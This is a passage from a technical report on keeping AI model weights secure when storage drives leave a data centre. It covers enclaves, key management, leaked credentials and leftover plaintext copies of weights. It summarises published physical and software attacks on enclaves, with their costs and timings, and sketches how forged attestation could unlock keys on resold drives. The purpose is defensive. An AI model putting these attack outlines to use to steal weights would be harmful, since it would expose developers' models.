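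Confidential mode also slows transfers between the processor and each GPU to about 10 GB/s, and to 3.5 GB/s in one of Asad and Grunseid's tests. The slowdown matters little for saving checkpoints. If a host's 14 GB shard comes from eight GPUs, each sends 1.75 GB, which takes half a second even at the lower speed.

### Training is harder to protect than inference

Most of these designs cover inference, which means running a finished model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explicitly leave training out of scope. But training produces the checkpoints, and a large training run uses hundreds or thousands of servers.

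The main obstacle is the network between servers. Training clusters usually let network cards read GPU memory directly (GPUDirect RDMA), but according to Asad and Grunseid, confidential mode blocks this on current hardware. Data has to go from the GPU to its server's processor, across the network to another processor, and then to the other GPU, crossing the slow encrypted link between GPU and processor at both ends. They didn't measure the resulting slowdown, but a 400 Gbit/s network card can carry 50 GB/s, about five times what that link can. Even the 13% slowdown they measured inside one server would add a week to a 54-day run.

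A new standard, TDISP, should eventually avoid the detour by letting a GPU and a network card join the confidential VM directly. The system Asad and Grunseid tested did not support it yet.

Developers can protect the data keys without waiting for this. Each training host could run a small enclave on its main processor that only encrypts and decrypts shards. To save a checkpoint, the training program would pass its shard to the enclave, which would generate the data key, encrypt the shard and have the key service wrap the key. To resume, the enclave would obtain the key through attestation and return the decrypted shard without revealing the key.

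Asad and Grunseid measured about 13.9 GB/s for decryption on one processor core, so one core would decrypt a 14 GB shard in about a second. An HSM would take hours to decrypt the shards for the whole cluster.

An intruder could still read the weights in the training program's memory, but would have to get the weights themselves, not just a 32-byte key, past any limit on outgoing data. The small enclave therefore offers much of the benefit for retired drives with little overhead, though it has to refuse requests for other runs' shards.

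### What OpenAI, Anthropic and others have proposed

OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) proposed six security measures, starting with trusted computing for AI chips. OpenAI wanted GPUs that could prove their authenticity and keep weights encrypted until they were loaded onto the chip. Each GPU would also have its own cryptographic identity, so that a developer could encrypt weights for a particular group of GPUs. Anyone who obtained a retired drive would then need one of those GPUs to decrypt the weights on it.

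Current GPUs provide attestation, the first part of this, but generally still receive the weights from an enclave on the main processor. OpenAI itself called the technology nascent and warned that GPUs would probably have vulnerabilities, as main processors had.

In the same proposal, OpenAI expected data centres to prohibit data-bearing devices from entering or leaving and to require data destruction. Taken literally, that would keep even encrypted drives in the building. OpenAI evidently saw encryption as one layer of protection among several, and did not present it as a reason to let drives leave.

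A year later, Pattern Labs and Anthropic examined the design in more detail and considered keeping the weights of the most dangerous models confidential even from the developer. The developer would either train inside an enclave, or train on heavily secured servers and destroy the unencrypted weights as soon as it had encrypted a copy. The second option is feasible today, but the servers' drives may contain plaintext from before the encryption.

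Later work has mostly concerned inference. Cohere, another model developer, offers Model Vault Encrypted, which its *Security Model* describes as protecting prompts and responses from whoever operates the infrastructure. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* gives a probability of about 70% that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch similar systems by mid-2027. Such systems could also keep weights encrypted outside the enclave. TechRadar reported that OpenAI's hardware chief had called for secure execution paths in processors and accelerators, which suggests that the company still considered the hardware inadequate.

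### Attacks on enclaves

Since late 2024, researchers have shown that people with physical access to a server can defeat its enclaves cheaply.

| Attack | Access and cost | What it obtained | Products affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (December 2024) | Brief access to a memory module, about $10 | Forged attestation | AMD SEV-SNP |
| Battering RAM (2025) | A device fitted between processor and memory, about $50 | Secrets from enclave memory | AMD SEV-SNP and Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory |
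| WireTap (September 2025) | A similar device, under $1,000 | A key that signs attestation reports | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | A similar device, under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from an AMD confidential VM | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory |

AMD responded to BadRAM with a firmware update that checks the memory when the server starts. Battering RAM bypasses that check because its device behaves normally during startup.

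TEE.fail matters most for AI servers because it affects recent processors. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, extracted an attestation key from an Intel server that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. They could then sign reports for software running with no protection. They also presented an NVIDIA GPU report from a different computer as their own, so also requiring a GPU report didn't stop them. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* puts the time needed for the attack at about 15 minutes, compared with under 45 for WireTap.

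These attacks exploit the processor's memory encryption, which, like AES-XTS on a drive, always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext. Changing this requires new hardware, according to *TEE Anchor* (2026), and Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has ruled out a software update.

Intel and AMD both consider such physical attacks out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the position Intel took on WireTap and Battering RAM, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD therefore plans no mitigations. RAND's two highest security levels require enclaves to protect against physical attack. A developer aiming for those levels can't get that protection from these processors and has to rely on guards, locked racks and staff who watch each other.

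Guards don't help against attacks that need only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes one on AMD's EPYC Milan processors. It extracts the secret seed behind the keys that sign each processor's attestation reports, so someone could buy a second-hand server and run the attack on it at leisure. A cautious developer would stop releasing keys to that generation of processors.

### Forged attestation and drives that have already left

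Suppose a developer releases a scratch drive that contains an encrypted copy of the example model and its wrapped data key. The drive's buyer gets a server with a vulnerable processor, extracts the processor's attestation key in their own laboratory and forges a report that describes the developer's approved image. If the key service accepts reports with the right measurements from any genuine processor, it will unwrap the data key and send it to the buyer. The drive may have left the facility years before anyone discovered the attack.

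The buyer also has to reach the key service, so the developer should keep the service on an internal network and require a valid credential along with the attestation. Attestation should supplement the other conditions for releasing a key.

The developer can also accept only particular processors. Chuang and colleagues suggest approving individual processors in places known to be physically secure, or verifying that the hardware is in a secure cloud facility. A developer with its own data centres can easily approve individual processors because it knows which servers it owns, but this is harder for one that rents from a cloud provider. Intel has published a scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which an operator signs a statement that it controls a particular machine, but *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* notes that the tools for it had not yet been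 released.

A list of approved processors doesn't stop an employee who can spend 15 minutes alone with a server on the list. If a developer sells an old server but leaves it on the list, the buyer can extract a key that the service still trusts, so the developer should remove each server from the list before it leaves the building.

Disabling the wrapping keys of finished runs limits the damage further, and destroying them removes it, because no attestation, real or forged, can release a destroyed key.

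### Keys sealed to one machine

An enclave that restarts often may keep its key on the local drive to avoid requesting it from the key service each time. Before saving the key, the enclave seals it, which means encrypting it with a secret that only that machine can produce. The secret may come from the processor or from a trusted platform module (TPM), a small security chip found in most servers. Usually the machine will unseal the key only if it has started the same approved software.

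The local drive then contains the encrypted weights and the sealed data key. Someone who buys only the drive can't unseal the key, but someone who also buys the server can reinstall the drive, start the approved software and let the machine unseal the key into its own memory. That buyer has unlimited time and physical access, which the attacks above require. If an attacker can extract the seed from which the sealing secret is derived, as on EPYC Milan, the buyer may not even need the approved software.

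Sealing also affects drives that leave without their server. If a scratch drive fails and goes back to the manufacturer, the sealed key on it can still be unsealed for as long as the original server retains its sealing secret. Whoever retires that server has to account for this, even if the drive left three years earlier.

When a server and its drive leave together, the developer can take these steps:

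1. Remove the server from the key service's list of approved machines and revoke its credentials.
2. Delete the sealed key, if the drive still works. A copy may survive in a solid-state drive's hidden areas, so this isn't enough by itself.
3. Reset the secret that sealed the key. Clearing a TPM replaces the secret it uses for storage. For keys sealed by the processor, the method depends on the model.
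4. Restore a saved copy of the sealed key, start the old software and confirm that the machine can no longer open it. Then delete that copy.

According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an SGX factory reset gives a server a new identity and invalidates the operator's old endorsements. The developer still needs to test whether old sealed keys open after the reset. They may, because some processors derive sealing keys from a secret that is fixed during manufacturing and that the owner can't change.

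If the server no longer works or its secret can't be reset, the developer should keep or destroy the chip that contains the secret. Sending the drive and the server to different buyers is a weaker precaution, since a determined collector could acquire both.

A simpler design does not seal long-lived data keys. The enclave can request the data key again after each restart, or seal a temporary key that protects only its local cache. The developer can then retire the server without affecting any checkpoint, and a sealed temporary key cannot decrypt data on any other drive.

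## How keys leak from training pipelines, and what a leak exposes

A training job that runs outside an enclave has to handle two secrets. One is the data key, the 32 bytes that decrypt a shard. The other is a credential, such as a password or access token, that the job uses to get data keys from the key service. If a credential leaks, the organisation can revoke it and check the key service's log to see whether anyone used it, but it can't revoke a leaked data key, which will still decrypt its shard on any drive that has already left the facility.

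### Where keys escape

When an engineer starts a training job, the scheduler, which assigns jobs to servers, reads a job file that names the program and its settings. The quickest way to give the program its credential is to put it in the job file as an environment variable, a named setting that the operating system passes to a program at startup. The file then goes into a code repository, and every program the job launches normally inherits the variable. Some teams skip the key service and put the data key itself in the variable, so every run that copies the job file uses the same key.

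| Where the secret escapes | Cause | Sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment variables | Child programs inherit them, and error reports may include them | The secret appears in an error report or experiment tracker | Have the job request a short-lived credential after it starts |
| Job files | An engineer writes the secret into a file that others copy | A scanner finds it, perhaps in an old commit | Use workload identity and revoke the old credential |
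| Notebooks | A notebook saves each cell's output with its code | A saved output contains a printed key | Keep production keys out of notebooks, and strip outputs before sharing |
| Container images | Deleting a file in a later layer leaves it in an earlier one | A scanner finds it when unpacking the layers | Supply secrets when the container starts, not when someone builds it |
| Logs | A debug setting prints whole requests | Searches of the logs find key material | Make the program print a placeholder instead of the key |
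| Crash dumps | The dump copies the program's memory | Dump files appear on local drives or in support tickets | Disable dumps, or encrypt them for a key held elsewhere |
| Shared service accounts | Many jobs use one account that can unwrap every run's keys | The log shows one account unwrapping keys for unrelated runs | Give each job its own identity, limited to its run |
| One fixed key | Each new run copies the last run's settings | Every shard has the same key identifier | Use a new key for each checkpoint, with an alert for old keys |

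Hosts usually store container images, logs and crash dumps on their local drives, which may also hold encrypted shards. A key in any of those files can leave the building on the same drive as the data it decrypts. On a solid-state drive, deleting the file first isn't enough to remove the key.

Workload identity removes the need to store a credential. When a job starts, the cluster gives it a signed token that identifies the job and expires after a short time, for example 15 minutes. The key service checks the signature and unwraps only the keys for that job's run. A token that ends up in a log will probably have expired by the time anyone finds it.

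A data key never expires, so the program should request it just before saving or loading and erase it straight afterwards. Erasure is hard to guarantee in Python, the usual language for training code, because Python can leave copies of a value in memory. A small helper program in a lower-level language can hold the key instead. On Linux, the helper can also exclude the key's memory from its own crash dumps. A dump of the whole server's memory may still contain the key, as well as plaintext weights, so these dumps need to be encrypted or disabled separately.

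Secret scanners search files for leaked credentials, but they are poorly suited to finding data keys. Many access tokens start with a recognisable prefix, and a scanner can test whether they work by contacting the service that issued them. A data key is 32 random bytes, with no prefix and no issuing service to contact. An organisation can add a fixed prefix wherever its software writes a key as text, and put a dummy key in a log to check that the scanner finds it.

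### CircleCI's stolen keys

CircleCI builds and tests software automatically for other companies, and stores the credentials those builds need. It disclosed a breach in January 2023 and reported that malware had infected an engineer's laptop on 16 December 2022 without triggering the antivirus software. The malware stole the cookie from a session that had already passed two-factor authentication, which let the attacker impersonate the engineer from another machine. The engineer's job included generating access tokens for production systems, and the attacker used that access to reach databases that held customers' environment variables, tokens and keys.

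The attacker explored the systems on 19 December and copied the data on 22 December. All the stolen data was encrypted at rest, but the attacker also extracted encryption keys from a running process. Keeping the wrapping keys in an HSM would not by itself have prevented this.

CircleCI began investigating on 29 December, after a customer reported suspicious activity. It shut down the engineer's access on 4 January, 13 days after the theft, and replaced all potentially exposed production hosts within six hours. Replacing customers' GitHub tokens took a week. CircleCI told customers to replace every secret they had stored with it. The UK's Ministry of Justice used CircleCI to deploy software, and its *Incident on 2023-01-05* (2023) gives a repair time of 673 hours and 34 minutes, or about four weeks.

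When CircleCI published its account, fewer than five customers had reported unauthorised access to their other systems. The company advised customers to use OIDC tokens, a standard form of workload identity, to avoid storing long-lived credentials.

The attacker had to copy both the encrypted data and the keys out of CircleCI's systems, but the buyer of a retired drive would already have the encrypted data and would need only the keys.

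### Microsoft's lost signing key

In 2023, Microsoft discovered that Storm-0558, a hacking group operating from China, had one of Microsoft's signing keys. Microsoft used the key to sign tokens that prove to its mail systems that a user has logged in, so the group could forge tokens and read email. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a missing check in the mail software let forged tokens open enterprise accounts too. A signing key can leak in many of the same ways as a key that encrypts data.

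Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) traced the loss of a signing key to a system crash in April 2021. According to that account, a race condition, an error that depends on the timing of events, left the key in the crash dump, which should not have contained it. Staff moved the dump from an isolated network to a debugging environment on the internet-connected corporate network, and Microsoft's scanners missed the key. Storm-0558 later took over the account of an engineer who had access to that environment. Microsoft called this the most probable explanation, but it had no direct evidence of the theft because its logs from the time no longer existed.

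In March 2024, Microsoft added a correction saying it had not found a crash dump containing the key. The race condition had affected whether the dump could leave the secure environment, not whether the dump could contain the key. Microsoft still thought that operational errors had let the key out, and that the group had then used the engineer's account to find it in a debugging environment.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated the intrusion, criticised the original explanation. ITPro's *Microsoft slammed for "cascade of security failures" during 2023 email breach response* quotes the Board's finding that Microsoft had only theorised that the crash-dump route was technically feasible. Lawfare considered the route "theoretically possible" rather than "most probable". The case therefore doesn't prove that a crash dump leaked the key, but disabling or encrypting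 dumps is easy enough to be worth doing.

The evidence about the key's age is firmer. Duo's *CSRB Microsoft Should Refocus on Security After Cloud Intrusion* quotes the Board's report that Microsoft issued the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, but delayed its removal. According to BTW Media's *Microsoft Storm-0558 and the signing key failure*, the Board found that Microsoft had stopped replacing these keys manually in 2021, after the process contributed to a major outage. Microsoft had no automated way to replace the keys and no alert for ageing ones.

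If Microsoft had retired the key on schedule, its mail systems would have rejected tokens signed with it in 2023. Retiring a data key doesn't give the same protection, because a drive's buyer who has the old key can decrypt the data without needing any system to accept the key. Missing logs are a problem for data keys too, so an organisation that releases drives should keep its key service's logs for as long as the data on those drives remains sensitive.

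### How common exposed secrets are

The largest recent count is in GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked secrets, so it benefits from alarming figures, but it does state what it scanned:

| What GitGuardian examined | What it found |
|---|---|
| About 1.94 billion public commits on GitHub in 2025 | 28.65 million new secrets written into code, up 34% in a year |
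| Public repositories that it monitored | 5.6% contained at least one secret |
| Internal repositories | 32.2% contained at least one secret |
| GitLab servers and Docker registries left open to the internet | 80,000 credentials, of which 10,000 still worked |
| Data that the Shai-Hulud 2 malware stole from 6,943 machines | 33,185 different secrets, at least 3,760 still valid |

The leaked secrets are mostly passwords, access tokens and similar credentials, so the figures don't show how often checkpoint keys leak. They do suggest that keeping a repository private makes people less careful. About 28% of the internal leaks occurred entirely outside code, in tools such as Slack and Jira, where staff often paste credentials while fixing an urgent problem.

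The malware data is the most relevant to retired drives. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, including settings files, build outputs and caches. About 59% of the machines were servers that build and test software, not personal computers. Deleting a key from the obvious file may therefore leave several copies on the drive.

GitGuardian also retested credentials that were valid when they leaked in 2022, and over 64% still worked in January 2026. Organisations evidently find it hard to replace even secrets they can revoke.

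In November 2025, the cloud security company Wiz examined the companies on the Forbes AI 50 list, and SecurityWeek reported that 65% of those with a presence on GitHub had leaked verified secrets. Wiz searched places including full commit histories, deleted copies of repositories, and workflow logs, according to Apostol's *Two-Thirds of Top AI 50 Companies Leaked Sensitive Data on GitHub*. The number of public repositories was a poor guide to the risk. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Leading AI Companies Found With Verified Secrets Leaks* describes one company that had leaked secrets despite having no public repositories and only 14 members, and another that had 60 public repositories and no leaks.

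TechRepublic's *AI Giants Accidentally Leaking Secrets on GitHub* reports that an unnamed AI company leaked a token for Hugging Face, a model-hosting service, that gave access to about 1,000 private models. Encryption by the hosting service doesn't prevent this, because the service decrypts files for anyone with a valid token. If the company had encrypted the models before uploading them, the token alone would have given access only to ciphertext. The company could at least revoke the token to prevent further downloads.

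### Why a leak is worse after a drive has left

If a data key leaks while all the drives are still in the building, the thief still needs access to the ciphertext. That may give the organisation time to close the route into its network, re-encrypt the data it still needs under new keys, and sanitize the drives before releasing them.

An organisation can't contain a key leak for a drive it has already released. The drive's new owner has permanent access to the ciphertext, and destroying the organisation's own copies of the key doesn't affect the stolen one. The organisation also can't detect the decryption, because it happens on somebody else's computer.

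### How many drives one key exposes

The number of drives at risk depends partly on how often drives fail. Backblaze, a cloud storage company, publishes failure statistics for its own hard drives. Backblaze reported a failure rate of 1.36% for 2025, across 344,196 drives. If a fleet of 10,000 drives fails at about 1.4% a year and every failed drive goes back to the manufacturer, then over three years

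10,000 × 0.014 × 3 = 420

drives leave. If the organisation has used one data key throughout, a single leak may expose all 420.

The failure rate varies. *Q2 2026 Drive Stats* (Doyle, 2026) reported an annualised rate of 1.73% for April to June 2026, which would raise the three-year total to about 520. Rates differed much more between individual models. Three had no failures, a common 22 TB drive had a rate of 0.55%, and a 10 TB model with an average age of over eight years had a rate of 9.33%. An organisation that has its own failure records should therefore use them.

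The facility should also count the drives that leave in working order. If it replaces a fifth of its drives every year and resells the old ones, about 6,000 more will leave in three years.

Using more keys reduces the exposure, but how much depends on how long each key's ciphertext stays on the drives. A leaked monthly key can expose more than the 12 or so drives that fail that month, because a drive that fails two years later may still hold that month's checkpoints. The table below counts only failed drives and assumes a fleet of ten pools of 1,000 drives, with each checkpoint spread over one pool.

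| Use of keys | How long the ciphertext stays on the drives | Released drives exposed by one leaked data key |
|---|---|---|
| One key for the whole fleet | Three years | 420 |
| A new key each month | Three years | Up to 420, with one month's checkpoints on each |
| A new key each month | Up to two months | About 23 |
| A new key for each checkpoint | Three years | 42, with one share on each |
| A new key for each checkpoint | One week | 0.3 on average |

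The shorter periods apply only if new data really overwrites the old. A solid-state drive may keep the old ciphertext longer, so its owner should use the three-year figures unless the drive has been purged.

A key for each checkpoint also limits how much of the model a leak reveals. The 42 drives that leave one pool in three years hold 42 of the 1,000 shares of a given checkpoint, or 4.2% of it. Now suppose that the pool uses a single fixed key, and that each of those drives holds randomly placed shares of 100 checkpoints. Someone who collected all 42 drives would have 4,200 shares, which would cover about

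1 − 0.999⁴²⁰⁰ ≈ 98.5%

of the model's parameters, though from different points in training. Even such a mix would probably be far more useful to a thief than 4.2% of one checkpoint.

If each checkpoint has its own key, the organisation can also destroy that key as soon as it deletes the checkpoint, so the key can't leak later. But separate data keys offer little protection if someone steals a credential that can unwrap all of them, which is another reason to give each run its own wrapping key.

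### Responding to a suspected leak

An organisation that suspects a leak should immediately revoke the credentials involved and stop all drives from leaving. It can then work out which keys leaked, which drives they decrypt, and where those drives are.

After a leak, the organisation should list every data key that the compromised program, account or host held or could have requested since the earliest possible date of the intrusion, not just since its discovery. CircleCI, for example, told its customers to investigate from 16 December, the day an employee's laptop was infected, although it found no unauthorised access before 19 December. If only a credential leaked, the key service's log may show that nobody used it to unwrap a data key. But reading a data key from a program's memory leaves no record in that log, so if an attacker could read the memory, the organisation should assume that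 every data key in it has leaked.

After a key leaks, the organisation needs to know which drives have ever held shards encrypted with it, including drives that held replicas and drives that have since failed. A storage system usually records only where each shard is now. The simplest solution is to keep a permanent record, under each drive's serial number, of every key used to encrypt data written to it. Without that record, the organisation has to assume that the leaked key opens every drive that has left the pool since the key was first used. It can exclude a drive that had its own outer encryption key if it destroyed that outer key before the intrusion.

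RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* recommends secure storage, chain-of-custody tracking and destruction for decommissioned hardware. An organisation that releases drives instead of destroying them relies more heavily on the tracking, so it should record who received each drive, when they received it, and what they agreed to do with it.

What the organisation can still do depends on the drive's location:

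| Location of the drive | What to do | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| In use in the pool | Re-encrypt live data under new keys | Old ciphertext may survive on the drive, so it needs a purge or destruction before it leaves |
| In the cage, waiting to leave | Purge or destroy it | None, if the purge or destruction succeeds |
| With a carrier, manufacturer or recycler | Ask for its return, or for proof of destruction | Somebody may already have copied it |
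| With a known buyer | Offer to buy it back | The buyer may have copied it |
| Unknown | Try to trace it through the reseller | Assume that whoever has the key can read it |

Neither re-wrapping nor cryptographic erase helps once the data keys themselves have leaked, even for drives still in the building.

The search for retired drives that a leaked key can open should begin with scratch drives from servers that ran the finished model, because a single one can hold a complete copy. Drives from the storage pool matter most when many went to the same reseller or recycler, because one buyer could have collected them. If the same person could have both a complete encrypted copy and its key, the organisation should respond as though the model has been stolen. It can rehearse the search by picking an old data key at random and timing how long it takes to list every drive the key would open.

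## Where unencrypted copies of the weights remain

Training and serving software writes weights to drives in many places besides the official checkpoint. If any of those copies are unencrypted, a drive's buyer can read them without a key, so an organisation can protect its keys perfectly and still fail the release test. Zhu and colleagues point out that existing model formats and deployment frameworks have little or no built-in support for confidentiality. Most tools therefore write plaintext unless the developer adds encryption.

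### From GPU memory to the storage pool

When the example run saves its checkpoint at step 10,000, each host's 14 GB shard starts out in GPU memory. PyTorch's *Distributed Checkpoint* (2022) describes how PyTorch, the most widely used training library, moves it to storage. Each process saves its own part of the model, so a checkpoint has at least one file per process. The asynchronous version, `async_save`, first copies the data to a staging area, by default the host's ordinary memory. Training then continues while a separate thread writes the copy to storage.

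The program should encrypt the shard after staging and before that write. PyTorch doesn't do this by default, and it writes to whatever path the developer has chosen, which may be on a local drive. PyTorch's file writer has an extension hook for transforming the data stream, which looks like a natural place to add encryption. However, the hook's module has a name that begins with an underscore, which in Python usually marks code that may change without notice. The writer also saves a separate `.metadata` file describing the tensors, so a developer who wants to keep the architecture secret has to encrypt that too.

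Shared storage can be slow, so some tools save to a fast local drive and upload the files later. *High performance checkpointing*, from SkyPilot, an open-source project for running AI jobs on rented machines, recommends this and reports that it made checkpointing 9.6 times faster. If the software encrypts the files only during the upload, the local drive has already stored them unencrypted. A host that saves 14 GB every half hour writes 672 GB a day, enough to fill a 3.84 TB drive in under six days.

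The share of the model on such a drive depends on the job. A host that keeps the same position throughout the run writes the same 0.1% of the parameters each time. But hosts fail and others take their places, and PyTorch can resume from a checkpoint on a cluster with a different layout, which changes each host's share. After several restarts, the old files on one local drive may cover much more than 0.1% of the parameters.

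Google's tool for large training jobs avoids local drives. According to Google Cloud's *Train large-scale machine learning models on GKE with Multi-Tier Checkpointing*, each host saves to a RAM disk, part of its memory that programs can use like a drive. The tool copies the checkpoint to other hosts and, at recommended intervals of 30 minutes or more, to Google's Cloud Storage. MaxText's *Multi-tier checkpointing* explains that after a failure, each host fetches its shard of the checkpoint from the fastest available source. The RAM disk takes a lot of memory. For GPUs with one partner host, Google Cloud recommends making it 6.6 times the size of the local checkpoint, or about 92 GB for a 14 GB shard.

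The backups eventually reach drives, and the tool never deletes them. With a backup every half hour, a 54-day run would leave 2,592 checkpoints, or about 36 PB. Google Cloud's sample retention rule thins out the hourly, daily and weekly backups but keeps the monthly and yearly ones forever. Google's storage service encrypts everything it stores, but an organisation that copies this design in its own data centre has to encrypt the backups itself.

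### Optimizer state on local drives

A job that doesn't have enough GPU memory can move part of its working data to ordinary memory or a local solid-state drive and read it back when needed. DeepSpeed, an open-source training library that started at Microsoft, can do this. According to DeepSpeed's *ZeRO*, it can move the optimizer state, which includes the 32-bit weights and both of Adam's running averages, and also the 16-bit weights. Both settings are off by default, and the developer chooses the directory.

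Encrypting checkpoints doesn't protect these files, because they are working data that the job reads and rewrites as it trains. They can also hold far more of the model than a checkpoint shard does. If a team fine-tunes the example model on eight large servers and moves all 12 TB of optimizer state to the servers' drives, each server stores 1.5 TB, including an eighth of the most precise copy of the model's weights. The drives from two of these servers would contain 25% of that copy, a share that RAND thought might already provide dangerous capabilities.

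DeepSpeed's *DeepNVMe* describes a component that can save a tensor from GPU memory to a local file. The component can use NVIDIA's GPUDirect Storage to make the transfer more efficient. GPUDirect Storage moves data between the GPU and the drive without passing it through the host's memory, so software on the host cannot encrypt the data before it reaches the drive. The developer can turn off the direct path and write to an encrypted volume, or rely on the drive's own encryption.

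Speed is a weak reason to leave this data unencrypted. In DeepSpeed's example, a tuned configuration read from a 2 TB drive at 3.69 GB/s and wrote to it at 3.18 GB/s. In the CryptoTensors test, one processor core encrypted about 6.9 GB/s, so one core could keep up with that drive. A server with eight faster drives would need several cores.

### Swap, hibernation and crash dumps

The operating system can write memory to a drive without the training program asking it to. When memory runs short, Linux moves pages that programs haven't used recently to swap space. The staged copy of a shard is in ordinary memory, so Linux can swap it out too. PyTorch can stage the copy in pinned memory, which the operating system can't swap out, but pinning is optional in one of its staging classes. The simplest solution is to turn swap off, as many training clusters do.

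Hibernation saves the contents of memory to a drive before the machine powers down. Servers rarely hibernate, but researchers' laptops and workstations do, and they may have a smaller model or a few layers of a large one loaded at the time.

Crash dumps can contain weights as well as keys. A dump of a program's ordinary memory doesn't normally include the GPU's memory, but it can include a shard that PyTorch has just staged. If a bug crashes a job on all 1,000 hosts during a save, each host may write its shard in plaintext to its local drive, and together the dumps would make up a complete checkpoint. NVIDIA's debugging tools can also dump GPU memory, and an engineer may switch this on to find a fault and forget to switch it off.

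### From storage to a running model

A finished model usually passes through several more programs before it is used. Many of them download files with `huggingface_hub`, Hugging Face's Python library. According to Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache*, the library saves these files by default in `~/.cache/huggingface/hub`, inside the user's home directory. It stores each file once, in a folder called `blobs`, and programs reach it through links in a folder called `snapshots`. Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system* shows two versions of a model linking to the same weight file. Deleting only the links therefore leaves the weights in `blobs`.

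Hugging Face's *Understand caching* describes a second cache in the library, which stores chunks (byte ranges of files) so that parts shared between files don't have to be downloaded twice. A clean-up script that looks only for whole files will miss it. Neither cache adds encryption. If the developer encrypted the model before uploading it, the whole-file cache contains ciphertext, and the loader can decrypt it in memory.

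vLLM, the serving program, normally downloads Hugging Face models into the same cache, so a server that has never been near the training cluster may have the complete model on its scratch drive. Moving the cache is easy, because the variable `HF_HOME` sets its location. But each user and each container can have a different setting, and a job that starts without the variable goes back to the home directory.

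Engineers then make new versions of the model. DeepSpeed can gather the pieces of a model from all the GPUs and save the 16-bit weights together, which for the example model produces a 2 TB copy. Merging a fine-tuned adapter (a small set of extra weights) into the model produces another 2 TB copy. Quantising the merged model to 4 bits produces a 0.5 TB copy, and compiling that into an engine, a file prepared for one type of GPU, commonly produces another of about the same size. A single conversion machine could end up holding four plaintext copies in different formats, totalling 5 TB. If the engineer deletes the 2 TB copies but keeps the engine, the remaining copy is the smallest and the easiest for a thief to run.

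The table shows what each of these tools does with weights before the developer adds any encryption.

| Tool | What it writes | Where it goes | Encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, `async_save` | One or more files per process | Memory, then the developer's chosen path | None by default |
| SkyPilot, cached mode | Checkpoint files | Local disk, then a cloud bucket | None on the local disk by default |
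| Google Cloud, multi-tier checkpointing | Shards and copies of them | Memory of several hosts, then Cloud Storage | By Cloud Storage, on arrival |
| DeepSpeed, offload to a drive | Optimizer state and, optionally, 16-bit weights | A local directory | None by default |
| Hugging Face library | Downloaded files, and chunks of files | The user's home directory | None added |
| vLLM | Downloaded files | Normally the Hugging Face cache | None added, but it can load weights encrypted with Tensorizer |

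### Evaluation machines, snapshots and backups

Before releasing a model, developers test it on other machines, which may belong to another team or an outside evaluator. Any machine that loads the weights may keep a copy of them. RAND observed that most uses of a model don't require free access to all its weights, and recommended interfaces that make copying difficult. An evaluator who only needs the model's answers can send questions to a server that already runs it. Research that needs the weights, such as work on the model's internal structure, can run on a few designated machines whose drives never leave the facility.

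Snapshots preserve a volume as it was at one moment, so they can contain plaintext that was deleted later. If a team starts encrypting its checkpoints in June, a snapshot from May still contains the unencrypted ones. A snapshot of a running virtual machine may also include its memory, which holds both the weights and the data key.

A nightly backup of home directories will copy the Hugging Face cache unless somebody has excluded it. This can put unencrypted weights on storage that belongs to the office IT department, whose staff have no reason to expect a model there and may retire the drives under ordinary rules.

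### Why deleting the file doesn't clean the drive

Deleting a file usually removes its directory entry and marks the space as free, but leaves the contents in place. On a hard disk, overwriting the contents erases them, except in failing blocks that the drive has replaced.

Solid-state drives are harder to clean because flash memory can't be overwritten in place. The drive writes data in pages of several kilobytes but can erase only whole blocks of many pages. When a program overwrites a file, the drive writes the new version to fresh pages, marks the old pages as stale, and erases them when it needs the block. Moving data to even out wear leaves more stale copies behind, and the drive may never erase blocks that have worn out.

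A 30 TB drive with the same proportion of spare memory as the drive in NIST's draft would have about 4 TB that the host can't address, enough for eight copies of the example model at 4 bits per weight.

Operating systems can use a command called TRIM to tell a solid-state drive which addresses they no longer need. Many drives then immediately return zeros for those addresses, even if the flash still contains the data. A search through the drive's normal interface would miss this data, which someone might still recover by removing the chips and reading them directly.

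For *Reliably Erasing Data from Flash-Based Solid State Drives* (2011), Michael Wei and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego wrote recognisable patterns to drives, tried to erase them, then took the drives apart and read the chips directly. The usual methods for overwriting a single file all failed, leaving between 4% and 75% of the files' contents on the solid-state drives. Overwriting the whole addressable space twice was usually enough, but not always. The drives' built-in erase commands worked when manufacturers had implemented them correctly, but one drive reported success and left all its data intact.

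Drives have improved since then. In 2017 the NVMe standard, which most server solid-state drives follow, added a sanitize command that also covers the areas a host can't address. Many drives now encrypt everything internally, so someone who reads the chips gets ciphertext and needs the drive's controller to decrypt it. So an owner can't use the 2011 percentages to estimate how much data remains on a modern drive. But flash still can't be overwritten in place, so overwriting a single file is no more dependable than it was.

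Encrypting an existing volume can also leave plaintext on the drive. The program writes the ciphertext to the same address, but the drive stores it on new pages and may keep the plaintext on the old ones, so a used drive needs a purge first.

### Morgan Stanley's lost devices

The investment bank Morgan Stanley paid two US regulators a total of $95 million over equipment it retired without removing customers' data. When its wealth management business closed two data centres in 2016, it hired a moving company with no experience of destroying data, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2022). The mover was supposed to have a specialist firm wipe or destroy the devices, but it soon stopped using that firm and sold unwiped devices to another, which believed they had already been wiped.

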